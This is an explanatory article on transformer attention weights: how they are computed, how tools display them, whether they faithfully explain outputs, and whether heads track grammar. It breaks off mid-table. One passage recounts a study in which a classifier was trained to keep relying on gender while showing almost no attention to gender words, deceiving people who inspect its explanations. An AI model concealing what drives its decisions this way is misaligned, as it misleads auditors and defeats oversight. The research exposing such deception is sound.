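# Showing attention weights in language models and letting people correct them

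## What are attention weights, and why would anyone want to change them?

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a set of attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and determine how much information the token takes from each available token, including itself. People can display these weights, and because the displays seem to show which parts of the text the model is using, many have treated them as explanations of its output. People can also overwrite the weights. Someone whose chatbot keeps missing one instruction in a long prompt might want to increase the weights on that instruction, and an auditor might want a hiring model to stop attending to words that reveal an applicant's gender.

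### From scores to weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. It multiplies this vector by three matrices learned in training to get three shorter vectors, the token's query, key and value. Queries and keys determine which tokens a token attends to, and values are what it receives from them.

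To find the weights for one token, the model takes that token's query and matches it with the key of every token in view. The match is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Divided by a constant, this gives the attention score. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For all tokens at once, the formula is

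$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of a key (64 in the original model). The division by √*d<sub>k</sub>* is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. Large scores push the softmax towards all-or-nothing weights, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training then gets almost no signal to work with.

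Suppose a model has read "Paris is lovely" and is processing "lovely". The scores and values below are invented, and each value has two entries instead of 64.

| Token | Score | *e* to the score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| is | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.24) |
| lovely | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |
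| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | (0.76, 0.33) |

The output for "lovely" is the vector (0.76, 0.33), a blend of the three values in which "Paris" has the largest weight. Because the weights must add up to 1, raising one token's weight lowers the others. If the score of "is" rises from 1 to 2 and the other scores stay the same, the weights become 0.47 for "Paris", 0.47 for "is" and 0.06 for "lovely", and the output changes to (0.53, 0.53).

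### Heads, layers and the residual stream

A transformer does this many times over. Each unit that computes its own queries, keys, values and weights is called an attention head, and the heads work in parallel within layers. The original model had eight heads in each attention layer. Its encoder, which reads the source sentence, had six attention layers. Its decoder, which writes the translation, had twelve, six attending to the translation so far and six to the source. That makes 144 tables of weights for a single sentence pair, so anything presented as "the attention" of a transformer is a selection from these tables or an average of them.

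What people can learn from attention weights depends on what happens to each head's output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this using a residual stream, the running representation that the model keeps for each token. The stream starts as a vector that represents the token alone. Each head multiplies its blended values by its own output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Between attention layers, small feed-forward networks, which work on one token at a time, add their results too. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The model then turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

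A head therefore moves information from one token's stream to another's. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from is separable from what it takes. The queries and keys determine where, and the value and output matrices determine what. An attention weight shows only where the information comes from. In the example, the weight of 0.67 shows that "lovely" took most from "Paris", but not whether it took the fact that Paris is a city, that the word is a noun, or that it stood at the start of the sentence.

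### The mask

A model that writes text one token at a time has to learn to predict each token from the ones before it. The whole sentence is present during training, so the designers hide later tokens by changing their scores. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, and since *e* to the power of minus infinity is 0, those tokens get a weight of exactly 0. When the model processes "is", it can attend to "Paris" and "is" but not to "lovely".

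In today's software, the mask is a table of numbers that the program adds to the scores, with 0 where a token may attend and minus infinity where it may not. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a documentation page for a widely used library of language models, warns against the common mistake of filling the table with 1s for "attend" and 0s for "hide". Such a mask hides nothing, because the 0s leave the scores of later tokens unchanged and the 1s only raise the scores of permitted tokens slightly. Raising the scores of a few chosen tokens on purpose is the simplest form of attention steering, which means changing where a trained model attends while it runs, without altering its parameters. Raising the score of "is" from 1 to 2 was an example.

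### Why the weights are usually nowhere to be found

The table of attention weights is usually not kept in the computer's memory, ready for display. It has a row and a column for every token, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the size of the table. At the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 (2019) can read at once, one head's table has over a million entries. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) observed in *FlashAttention* that moving such tables takes more time than the arithmetic. The standard method writes all the scores to the graphics processor's main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back to multiply them by the values. On the A100, the chip they used, main memory delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. The memory next to the processing units delivers about 19, but it is far too small to hold the table.

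Their method, FlashAttention, processes the tokens in blocks that fit into the small memory and keeps only running totals. In the example, suppose "Paris" and "is" form the first block and "lovely" the second. The program subtracts the highest score so far, 2, from each score, so "Paris" counts *e*<sup>0</sup> = 1 and "is" counts *e*<sup>−1</sup> = 0.37. It stores the sum of these counts, 1.37, and the sum of the values multiplied by them, (1, 0.37). "Lovely" counts *e*<sup>−2</sup> = 0.14, which brings the totals to 1.50 and (1.14, 0.50). Dividing the second total by the first gives (0.76, 0.33), the same output as before, and the program never needs the whole row of finished weights. If a later block contains a higher score, the program rescales its totals, so the result is still exact. On a medium-sized GPT-2, Dao and colleagues reduced the data moved to and from main memory from 40.3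 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

Fused attention, the general name for implementations that do all these steps in one go, is now routine, and engineers are still improving it. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports a gain of about 7 percent over the fourth version of FlashAttention on one of its own benchmarks. Because fused attention doesn't store the table, anyone who wants to see attention must either run the slower basic version, which does, or recompute the part they need from the queries and keys. Fused attention also makes attention harder to change. According to Hugging Face, the FlashAttention-2 option in its library does not accept a free-form table of numbers to add to the scores.

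### Attention as word alignment

Researchers wanted to read attention weights before the transformer existed. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) tried to fix a weakness of early translation networks, which compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. For each French word it produced, their network computed a set of weights over the English words. They plotted these weights as a grid of grey squares. Most of the bright squares lay along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order. The order reversed at "European Economic Area", which is "zone économique européenne" in French. The network matched "zone" with "Area", then worked backwards through the other two English words. When it translated "the man" as "l' homme", the weights for the article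 also covered "man", which makes sense because the French article depends on the noun.

Translation researchers already called such a grid a word alignment. It records which source word each translated word comes from, and older translation systems used it to translate. Researchers could therefore read attention weights as alignments and check that reading against existing alignment tools. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared the most heavily weighted source word with the choice of a standard alignment program. The two agreed for 72 to 78 percent of words in five language directions, but for only 14.9 percent from German into English. The German-to-English weights seemed to be off by one word throughout, though the translations were good, and Koehn and Knowles had no intuitive explanation.

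Later work made the mismatch look less like a fault. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, found that attention matched human alignments fairly closely for nouns and differed from them almost twice as much for verbs, yet their system predicted verbs better than nouns. A verb often depends on its subject and object, so spreading the weights over the sentence may help the system translate it. For transformers, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, report that much of the weight goes to uninformative source tokens. The model seems to use these tokens to regulate how much it relies on the source and how much on the translation so far. Such weights are wrong as an alignment but may be quite a good account of what the model is doing.

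Working systems still use attention weights as word alignments, though only from hand-picked heads. *AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) describes a live speech translator built around Gemma 4, a general-purpose language model from Google. The system has to decide, word by word, whether it has received enough speech to commit to a translation. For each language pair, Fuxa and Macháček chose the eight heads that best tracked word alignments, and the system kept a drafted word only if those heads pointed to speech it had already received. Fused attention doesn't expose the weights, so they captured the queries and keys and recomputed the few rows they needed. Even in the selected heads, 81 percent of the attention mass (the sum of the weights on a group of tokens) fell on parts of the prompt other than the sentence being translated. The system beat the organisers' baselines for German and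 Italian, but its results for Chinese were mixed.

### Faithful and plausible

Comparing attention weights with a human alignment tests whether the weights look right to people, not whether they show what produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output.

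*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows that a model can use gender to make predictions while giving almost no attention to gender words. The researchers trained a classifier, a recurrent network with an attention layer, to tell physicians from surgeons by their short biographies, on data in which most surgeons were men and most physicians were women. It put about 50 percent of its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr." and was right 96.4 percent of the time. A model of the same type reached 93.3 percent without the gender words. They then trained the classifier again with a penalty on any attention to gender words. Attention to those words fell below 0.1 percent, but accuracy stayed at 96.4 percent, so the network was still using gender. Three graduate students looked at biographies with the most heavily weighted words highlighted.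 They judged that gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions when they saw the original model's weights, and none when they saw the penalised model's. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, giving the original model 3.00 out of 4 and the penalised model 2.67.

The experiment had only three readers, and its network had been trained to mislead. It proves that attention weights can be plausible and unfaithful, but it leaves open how often ordinary weights are both, which researchers have argued about since 2019. It does show that asking people whether a display makes sense can't settle that question. Jacovi and Goldberg draw the same conclusion about explanations in general, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing a display with a rationale, the words that a human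 annotator marks as the reason for a label, doesn't settle it either. As DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *ERASER*, agreement with rationales measures plausibility and does not establish that the model relied on those words.

### An explanation and a control

Changing attention weights is a different use from reading them to see what a model relies on. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) presented a tool for viewing the weights and proposed letting users modify them as a next step, which some earlier translation tools already allowed. Changing the weights won't necessarily change what the model relies on, even if they show it accurately, and may still be useful if they don't.

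The doctored classifier is a counterexample to the first. Moving nearly all its attention off the gender words left its predictions as accurate as before. This was possible because a recurrent network passes information from word to word before the attention step, so other words still carried the information about gender. Pruthi and colleagues checked this on a simpler task, guessing a person's gender from a biography, where the pronouns gave the answer away. They set the weights on the pronouns to zero in two networks they had trained to put little attention on those words. The recurrent network still got over 99 percent right, while the other, which had no connections between words before the attention step, fell to about 50 percent, or chance. No one could have told from the weights alone which network the edit would affect.

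Changing attention weights can be useful even if the weights don't explain the model's output. Nobody treats the zeros in the mask as an explanation, but every transformer that generates text depends on them to hide later words. They work because the head's output is computed from the softmax of the scores, so changing the scores changes the output unless the values happen to cancel out, whether or not the weights revealed anything beforehand. Testing the model's answers can then show whether the change survives the later layers and does what the user wanted.

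A control is easier to test than an explanation. Researchers can make the change and check whether the output moves as intended and whether anything else gets worse. An explanation has to be compared with a reasoning process that nobody can observe directly, so researchers use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these measures can vary across tasks and models, and that validating faithfulness is still an open problem.

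## How can attention be displayed so that a person can read it?

The smaller version of BERT, a model Google released in 2018 to analyse text, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total. Each head computes a weight from every token to every token. A page of text is about 500 tokens, so it produces 500 × 500 × 144 = 36 million weights. A 4K screen has 8.3 million pixels, so showing one weight per pixel would take more than four screens.

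Models that write text mask later tokens, so for the same prompt only 125,250 of each head's 250,000 weights can be above 0. But the large ones have many more heads. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for download in 2024, has 126 layers of 128 heads and computes about 2 billion weights for the prompt. Every token it then writes adds a row to each of its 16,128 tables. A display that people can read has to leave out or merge almost all of these numbers.

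### Views of a single head

The oldest design is the heat map, a grid in which the shade of each square stands for one weight. Bahdanau and colleagues used it for translated sentences, where it works well, but at 500 tokens the grid has 250,000 squares and the labels are unreadable. Many tools therefore show one row at a time by shading the words of the text itself. *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool in which the user clicks on a token and the other words darken according to the weight that this token gives them. This display is easy to read because the text stays in its normal order. However, it covers only one token in one head, and BERT computes 72,000 such rows for the 500-token prompt.

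Developers also have to decide how to turn a weight into a colour. In *Towards Explainable AI*, Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021) highlighted court documents for legal editors. They smoothed the weights over a five-word window, then rescaled them so that the lowest in each document became 0 and the highest became 1. The darkest word therefore looks equally important whether it had ten times the weight of the others or barely more.

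BertViz instead draws attention as lines (Vig, 2019, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*). Its head view prints the text in two columns and connects each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Heavier lines mean larger weights, and colours distinguish the heads if the user selects several. In one head of GPT-2, every word attended to the word before it. In another, the lines seemed to follow gender stereotypes. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", the word "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". The model's continuations also treated the nurse as the woman and the doctor as the man. Vig suggested that people looking for bias could investigate such patterns. The lines can't confirm that this head contributes to bias, because they show only one of 144 heads and the model might have written the same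 continuations without it.

Users can find a head to inspect in the model view, a grid of thumbnails with one row per layer and one column per head. The thumbnails show only the rough shape of each attention pattern, but that is enough to recognise some heads. For example, heads that link two sentences to each other have a cross-hatched shape, so someone studying how BERT decides whether the sentences mean the same thing can spot them in the grid.

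The neuron view shows how a single weight is computed. It displays the query of one token, the keys of the others, and their entry-by-entry products before they are summed into a score. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose weights faded with distance. The queries were almost identical across words, so the head seemed to respond to position rather than content, and a handful of entries accounted for most of the fading. None of the three views displays the values, so a heavy line may represent little information that the model uses.

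### Comparing whole heads

BertViz shows one text at a time, but a pattern in one sentence may not hold in the next. In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed many texts at once by plotting queries and keys instead of weights. For each head, they took the queries and keys of every token in 200 sentences, about 10,000 vectors of 64 numbers each, and projected them onto a two- or three-dimensional map, keeping similar vectors close together as far as possible. A query scores highly with keys that point in the same direction, so it should land near the keys of the tokens it attends to.

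Two adjustments make the map easier to read without changing any weight. The tool moves the cloud of keys onto the cloud of queries by adding the same vector to every key. This shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, so the softmax still produces the same weights. Scores of 5, 4 and 3, for instance, give the same weights as the 2, 1 and 0 in the "Paris is lovely" example. The tool can also multiply all the queries by some number and divide all the keys by it, which leaves every score unchanged, using the number that makes distance match the scores best. A rank correlation of −1 between distance and score would mean that a nearer key always had a higher score. The average was −0.938 for BERT's heads and −0.792 for GPT-2's, so distance is a rougher guide for GPT-2.

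The main screen shows the maps of all 144 heads side by side. (Dodrio, another tool, also has a grid of heads, but for one sentence at a time.) Several heads in BERT's third layer formed spirals, and in the one Yeh and colleagues examined most closely, each token attended to the next one. Where queries and keys overlapped, tokens mostly attended to themselves or to other copies of the same word. In GPT-2, many heads sent most of their attention to the first token, which is called an attention sink. Users can hide that token in the sentence view, and the tool then rescales the remaining weights. If the first token had 0.95 of the attention, rescaling makes every other link look twenty times as strong as it was.

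Like BertViz, the maps leave out the value vectors. They also mix tokens from different sentences, so a query and a key can appear next to each other even though the model never compared them.

Yeh and colleagues interviewed five machine-learning researchers before designing the tool and four people afterwards. Two took part both times, so there were seven in all. In the second round, the developers demonstrated the tool and some of their own findings before asking for opinions. Several interviewees thought the view of all heads was the most valuable part. One was sceptical about the spirals, because projection distorts distances, and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Another worried that so many heads and features might be overwhelming. The interviews didn't measure whether anyone understood a model better after using the tool.

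Li and colleagues narrow the choice of heads to inspect by ranking them. Their tool shows a grid with one cell per head, coloured by an estimate of how much that head matters to the prediction, and users can click a cell to see the head's weights. In a translation model with six layers of eight heads, only a few heads stood out. The estimate comes from a separate method, so if it is too low for a head, users may never look at that head. They illustrated the tool with three case studies but did not test it on users.

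### Averages over heads and layers

Displays for non-specialists usually merge the heads' weights into a single number per word. The table shows how merging can affect the weights of "lovely" in two invented heads.

| | Paris | is | lovely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Maximum | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

Averaging the two heads makes "lovely" appear to attend about equally to "Paris" and to itself, which neither head does. Taking the maximum keeps both strong links but hides that they belong to different heads. *AttViz* (Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues, 2020) lets the user switch between the mean, the maximum, the minimum and two measures of how much the heads disagree. It has room for these options because it leaves out links between different tokens and shows only how much each token attends to itself, on the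 assumption that this may indicate the token's relevance.

Averaging over layers as well merges heads with even less in common. In GPT-2, such an average would mostly show the first token, because so many later heads favour it. Some developers use only the last layer. *RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) presents an editor that underlines the words in a comment that a BERT-based classifier attends to when classifying the comment as toxic or not. The editor averages the weights over the heads of the last layer, counting only those from a special token used for the classification. By the last layer, though, every token's vector already contains information from other tokens, so a word may have a dark underline because of information that an earlier layer moved into its vector.

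Wright and colleagues chose attention largely for its speed, though they knew it was disputed as an explanation. It took 99 milliseconds, against 1,880 for a gradient-based method, which calculates how sensitive the output is to each word. They also marked the toxic words in 50 comments themselves, and the overlap with their marks was 0.87 for attention and 0.86 for gradients. This agreement is partly a result of tuning, because they had set the cut-off for flagging a word to match human marks. The overlap also measures only how plausible the underlines are, not how faithful they are to the model.

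### Do attention highlights help people?

If a display helps people understand a model, they should get better at predicting its output or noticing its mistakes. Few controlled trials have tested attention highlights this way, and the most relevant one used a recurrent network rather than a transformer. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) recruited 220 people online and divided them equally among five versions of a news-reviewing page. One version had no AI, one gave the AI's verdict on each story without an explanation, and the other three explained the verdict with a heat map of attention to keywords, charts of how much each article and source had counted, or both. The researchers arranged the stories so that the AI was right three times out of four. Towards the end, participants had to guess its verdict on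 four stories before seeing it.

People who saw the attention heat map guessed the AI's verdict correctly 54.65 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. People who saw all the explanations did significantly better, at 62.20 percent. The heat-map group also did worse than the group that saw only the verdicts, but not significantly. People did learn something from the heat map, since 63.5 percent of those who saw it mentioned keywords when asked how the AI worked, compared with 17.9 percent of those who saw only the verdicts. Knowing that the AI used keywords evidently wasn't enough for them to predict its verdicts.

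The heat map also lowered people's trust. Participants who saw it thought the AI was right 45.55 percent of the time, compared with 53.05 percent among those without an explanation, and they agreed with 51 percent of its verdicts, compared with about 70 percent in the other groups. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that the heat map may have kept people from trusting a crude system too much. But the AI was actually right 75 percent of the time, so the heat map made people's estimates less accurate. Verdicts counted as agreed with only if the participant had opened them, so some of the gap in agreement may come from people who had stopped opening them.

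For transformers, most of the evidence is about whether people like the highlights. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to sort 200 research articles each by type of study. The experts saw the model's suggestion, its probability, and an abstract that was either plain or marked to show attention weights averaged over the heads of the last layer. They rated the helpfulness of the probability above 4 out of 5, but that of the marked words at about 3 at best. Bars under the words scored between 1.57 and 1.75, lower than shaded backgrounds or darker text, although visualisation researchers consider length a more precise way to show a quantity. The experts felt least frustrated and thought they had performed best with plain text, perhaps because they already knew that layout. The highlights may have added little because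 the model's suggestions were already so accurate, with precision and recall of 97 percent.

RECAST had more participants and a better reception. Fifty people edited toxic comments with and without the tool, and 80 percent agreed that it helped them understand how comments get labelled as toxic. The classifier flagged only 2.4 percent of the comments edited with the tool, against 9.9 percent of those edited without it. But when 1,458 other people rated the edits, they found the ones made with the tool more toxic on average. The editors had learned to get comments past the classifier rather than to make them polite. It is unclear how much the attention underlines contributed to these results, because the tool also suggested other wordings and updated the toxicity score as people typed.

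Highlights may be more useful for finding things quickly. Norkute and colleagues gave two experienced legal editors machine-written summaries of court complaints to check against the originals. The highlights showed how much attention each word had received, averaged over the whole summary. The editors took a median of 83 seconds per case with these highlights and 148 without. Highlights that marked overlapping wording between the summary and the complaint saved almost no time. The editors also trusted the summaries more with the attention highlights, and one felt confident that a lightly shaded complaint contained no injuries. That confidence was risky because the model processed only the first 4,800 words of each document, so nothing after them was highlighted, whatever it contained.

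Two editors are too few to support a conclusion, and larger experiments have had mixed results. In a test with 61 people, described in *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, highlights based on attention weights did not demonstrably improve speed or accuracy. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students work on legal complaints, and AI-generated highlights cut their time by 30 percent with no loss of quality. One-sentence summaries made no difference, and adding them to the highlights reduced the gain.

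Even a clear gain in speed would be little evidence about the model, because any highlighting directs the reader's eye. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) cites older experiments in which students remembered highlighted passages better, and others in which irrelevant highlights impaired their comprehension. If readers finish sooner, the highlights probably fell on useful passages, but those passages may not have produced the model's output. Readers are also poor judges of whether highlights help them. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023) tested highlights from other methods, and most participants in every group called them helpful, though their performance showed that the highlights from two of the methods were not.

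### Who can see the weights

People can see a model's attention weights only if they, or someone willing to share the results, can run the model and read its internal calculations. Anyone with enough hardware can do this with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters, provided they work around fused attention. Companies that sell access to closed models run them on their own servers and generally return only text, sometimes with token probabilities. Returning the attention weights would also mean sending far more data. A 500-token prompt to Llama 3.1 405B produces 2 billion of them, which would take up 4 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nielsen and colleagues could test their highlights because they worked with a firm that used the model commercially, and they noted in 2024 that consumer chatbots did not readily offer such a feature.

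Research on displays has also concentrated on older models. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for explaining language models and lists BertViz among those for models like BERT, though BertViz also works on GPT-2. For models that only generate text, the survey's table has no attention display but several methods that work through the prompt, such as asking the model to write out its reasoning. This works with a closed model, but it produces more text, not a record of the model's attention.

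Another option is to delete a word from the prompt and see how the output changes. This takes one extra request per deleted word and needs no access to the model's internals. The change gives an attribution, a score for how much the word contributed to the output through any part of the model. An attention weight measures only one connection between two tokens in one attention head, so it can differ widely from the attribution, as it did in the classifier that Pruthi and colleagues trained to hide its use of gender.

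Some tools described as showing attention measure neither the model's attention nor its output. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents its method as a way to visualise attention without access to the model. The method looks up each word of the prompt in GloVe, an existing collection of word vectors, and adds the vectors together. It then removes one word at a time and calculates three scores: how much the total's direction changes, how much its length changes, and how the word's vector compares with the total entry by entry. It multiplies the three scores to get the word's importance. In the paper's example, "The AI system processes natural language effectively", the word "AI" scores 10.60 and "The" scores 0.0018.

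These scores come from the word vectors alone, so they would be the same for every chatbot that received the prompt. Adding vectors also discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get identical scores.

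## Do attention patterns show grammar and document structure?

In "the dog bit the man", "dog" is the subject of "bit" and "man" is its object. In "the man bit the dog", these roles are reversed. Linguists call such a link between two words a syntactic dependency. Every word except the main verb depends on exactly one other word, called its parent. In both sentences, "dog" and "man" depend on "bit", and each "the" depends on the noun after it. A parser is a program that works out these links. Linguists have marked the grammar of some large collections of text by hand, and researchers use these marks as an answer key.

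To test whether an attention head tracks a dependency, researchers take each word, find the other word the head gives the most weight to, and check whether the two are linked in the answer key. They also need a baseline, because position alone is often enough to guess which word another word depends on. The rule "choose the word two places to the left" correctly finds the verb for "man" in "bit the man", but in "bit the old man" it picks "the". A head counts as tracking the relation only if it clearly beats the best such rule.

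### Matching heads with an answer key

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran this test on the 144 heads of the smaller BERT, using annotated *Wall Street Journal* sentences. For each relation, the table gives the percentage accuracy of the best head and the best position rule.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Position rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle to verb | "up" to "gave" in "gave up" | 99.1 | 91.4 |
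| Determiner to noun | "the" to "man" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to verb | "man" to "bit" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | "court" to "case" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject to verb | "dog" to "bit" | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The head for direct objects was almost 47 points more accurate than the rule it was compared with, but the head for nouns that modify nouns did no better than always choosing the next word. No single head was good at grammar as a whole, so Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict each word's parent from the weights of all the heads together. It was right 61 percent of the time, or 77 percent when it also received word vectors. A classifier that received only word vectors and distances reached 58 percent, so the 77 percent was not due to the attention weights alone.

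Picking the best of 144 heads for every relation might produce some high scores by luck. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ruled this out by comparing trained BERT with a BERT that had random parameters. They used the larger BERT, which has 384 heads, and counted a link as correct in either direction. For objects, the best trained head scored 86.4 percent and the best random head scored 12.9 percent. But a complete parse tree built from a single head's weights was not much better than a tree that linked each word to the next.

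The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) measured the share of each head's attention that connected grammatically related words, rather than accuracy. It excluded attention to the first token, which received 57 percent of the total. The share was highest in the middle layers. But the head with the highest share, 42 percent, attended to the previous token regardless of what it was. Neighbouring tokens in the text had a 42 percent chance of being related, so the head got this score without responding to grammar.

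Some heads also link words across sentences when they refer to the same person or thing, such as a name and a later "she". Clark and colleagues found one BERT head that gave the most weight to a correct earlier mention 65 percent of the time. Choosing the nearest mention with the same main word was correct 52 percent of the time, and a simple set of hand-written rules was correct 69 percent of the time.

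### Does the model use the relation?

A match with the answer key doesn't show that the model uses the relation, because the test doesn't measure the values the head passes on or the model's output. Clark and colleagues accept this. They wanted to know what BERT had learned, and they count a head that tracks a relation as a finding even if the model doesn't always use it.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested whether BERT needs heads that match grammatical dependencies by interfering with its training. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In normal training, these heads appeared abruptly, and BLiMP scores jumped soon afterwards. When they penalised attention between grammatically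 related words, neither happened, so BERT seems to need this kind of attention to learn grammar. However, across training runs that differed only in their random starting point, how closely the heads matched dependencies did not correlate with grammatical ability. Rewarding this attention throughout training helped at first but then left the model worse at predicting words.

Most evidence on this question comes from old models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies published up to July 2025. BERT and its variants accounted for 58 percent of the results, and only 19 percent of the studies intervened in a model instead of only observing it. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) adapted the test to GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models. The mask in these models allows attention between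 two words in only one direction, so they used whichever weight was available. Matching heads again appeared suddenly, and in small GPT-2 models a penalty like Chen's again lowered BLiMP scores.

The most direct test on recent models comes from translation. To translate "it" into German, a model has to identify which noun the word refers to, because German pronouns have gender, and that noun may be in an earlier sentence. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied links between pronouns and their nouns in EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. They raised a head's weight on the link to 0.99 and checked whether the model preferred the correct translation more often. This worked with some heads, but the amount of attention a head normally gave to a link did not reliably predict its effect on performance.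 Maka and colleagues think the models have developed several heads that can do the same job.

Researchers can find heads that affect grammar by changing the heads' output. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of amplifying the output of three heads in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. BLiMP scores rose, or stayed level where they were already near the maximum, for sentences like "What did the dog bite?", in which the object is far from its usual place. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes a head in Llama 3 whose influence on the syntax of translations is up to three to five times that of the average head in its layer. These experiments measure effects on the model's output, so they are better evidence that the model uses a head for grammar than a match between the head's attention and a parser's analysis.

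Reading grammar from a model's internal vectors instead of its attention has the same problem. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) did this for 32 models and found that how well they could recover a parse tree from a model's vectors did not predict the model's BLiMP score.

### Dodrio

*DODRIO* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) presents Dodrio, a tool that shows a sentence's parse and attention weights on the same screen. The tool draws the sentence's dependencies as arcs between the words, using human annotations if there are any and a parser's output otherwise. Users can add a row for each head they want to inspect. Arcs above the words show the head's attention weights, and arcs below them show the dependencies that the most-attended-word test would predict. Pointing at a word highlights its links everywhere, so users can see where the head and the parse agree.

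To help users choose a head, Dodrio shows all of them as a grid of circles, coloured by two scores. The syntactic score is the head's accuracy on the relation it matches best. The semantic score measures how closely the attention that words receive follows how positive or negative they are. If the data has no sentiment scores, the tool instead uses an estimate of each word's importance to the prediction. Blue circles have a higher syntactic score, red ones a higher semantic score, and purple ones similar scores. The colour is darker when the higher of the two scores is larger. Larger circles show more important heads, with importance measured by default as the average of the head's largest weights.

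The colours can mislead because the syntactic score isn't compared with what a head could achieve from word position alone. In Clark's newspaper text, a head that always attended to the previous word would be right for 91.4 percent of particles, and on such text Dodrio would colour it dark blue even though it ignores grammar. A red circle, which marks a "semantic" head, can mean that attention falls on emotional words, not that the head links words with related meanings. A circle's default size shows how concentrated the head's attention is, which may have little to do with the head's effect on the output. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, every head had an importance close to 1, so all the circles were the same size.

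### From words to sentences

Dodrio's arcs work for single sentences, but a long document has far too many words for them. *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models* (Seo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) presents SAVIS, a tool that displays attention between whole sentences. SAVIS reduces a Wikipedia article of 2,233 tokens to a grid of 50 by 50 sentences. Users can point at a dot in the grid to read the two sentences, or open the token weights between them in BertViz.

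Any such display needs a rule for merging many weights into one number, and different rules can give opposite results. Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and a head is processing the first word of the reply. The weights below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Sentence | Weights | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop smoking | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Your last blood test came back normal | 0.03, 0.03, 0.05, 0.09, 0.02, 0.03, 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

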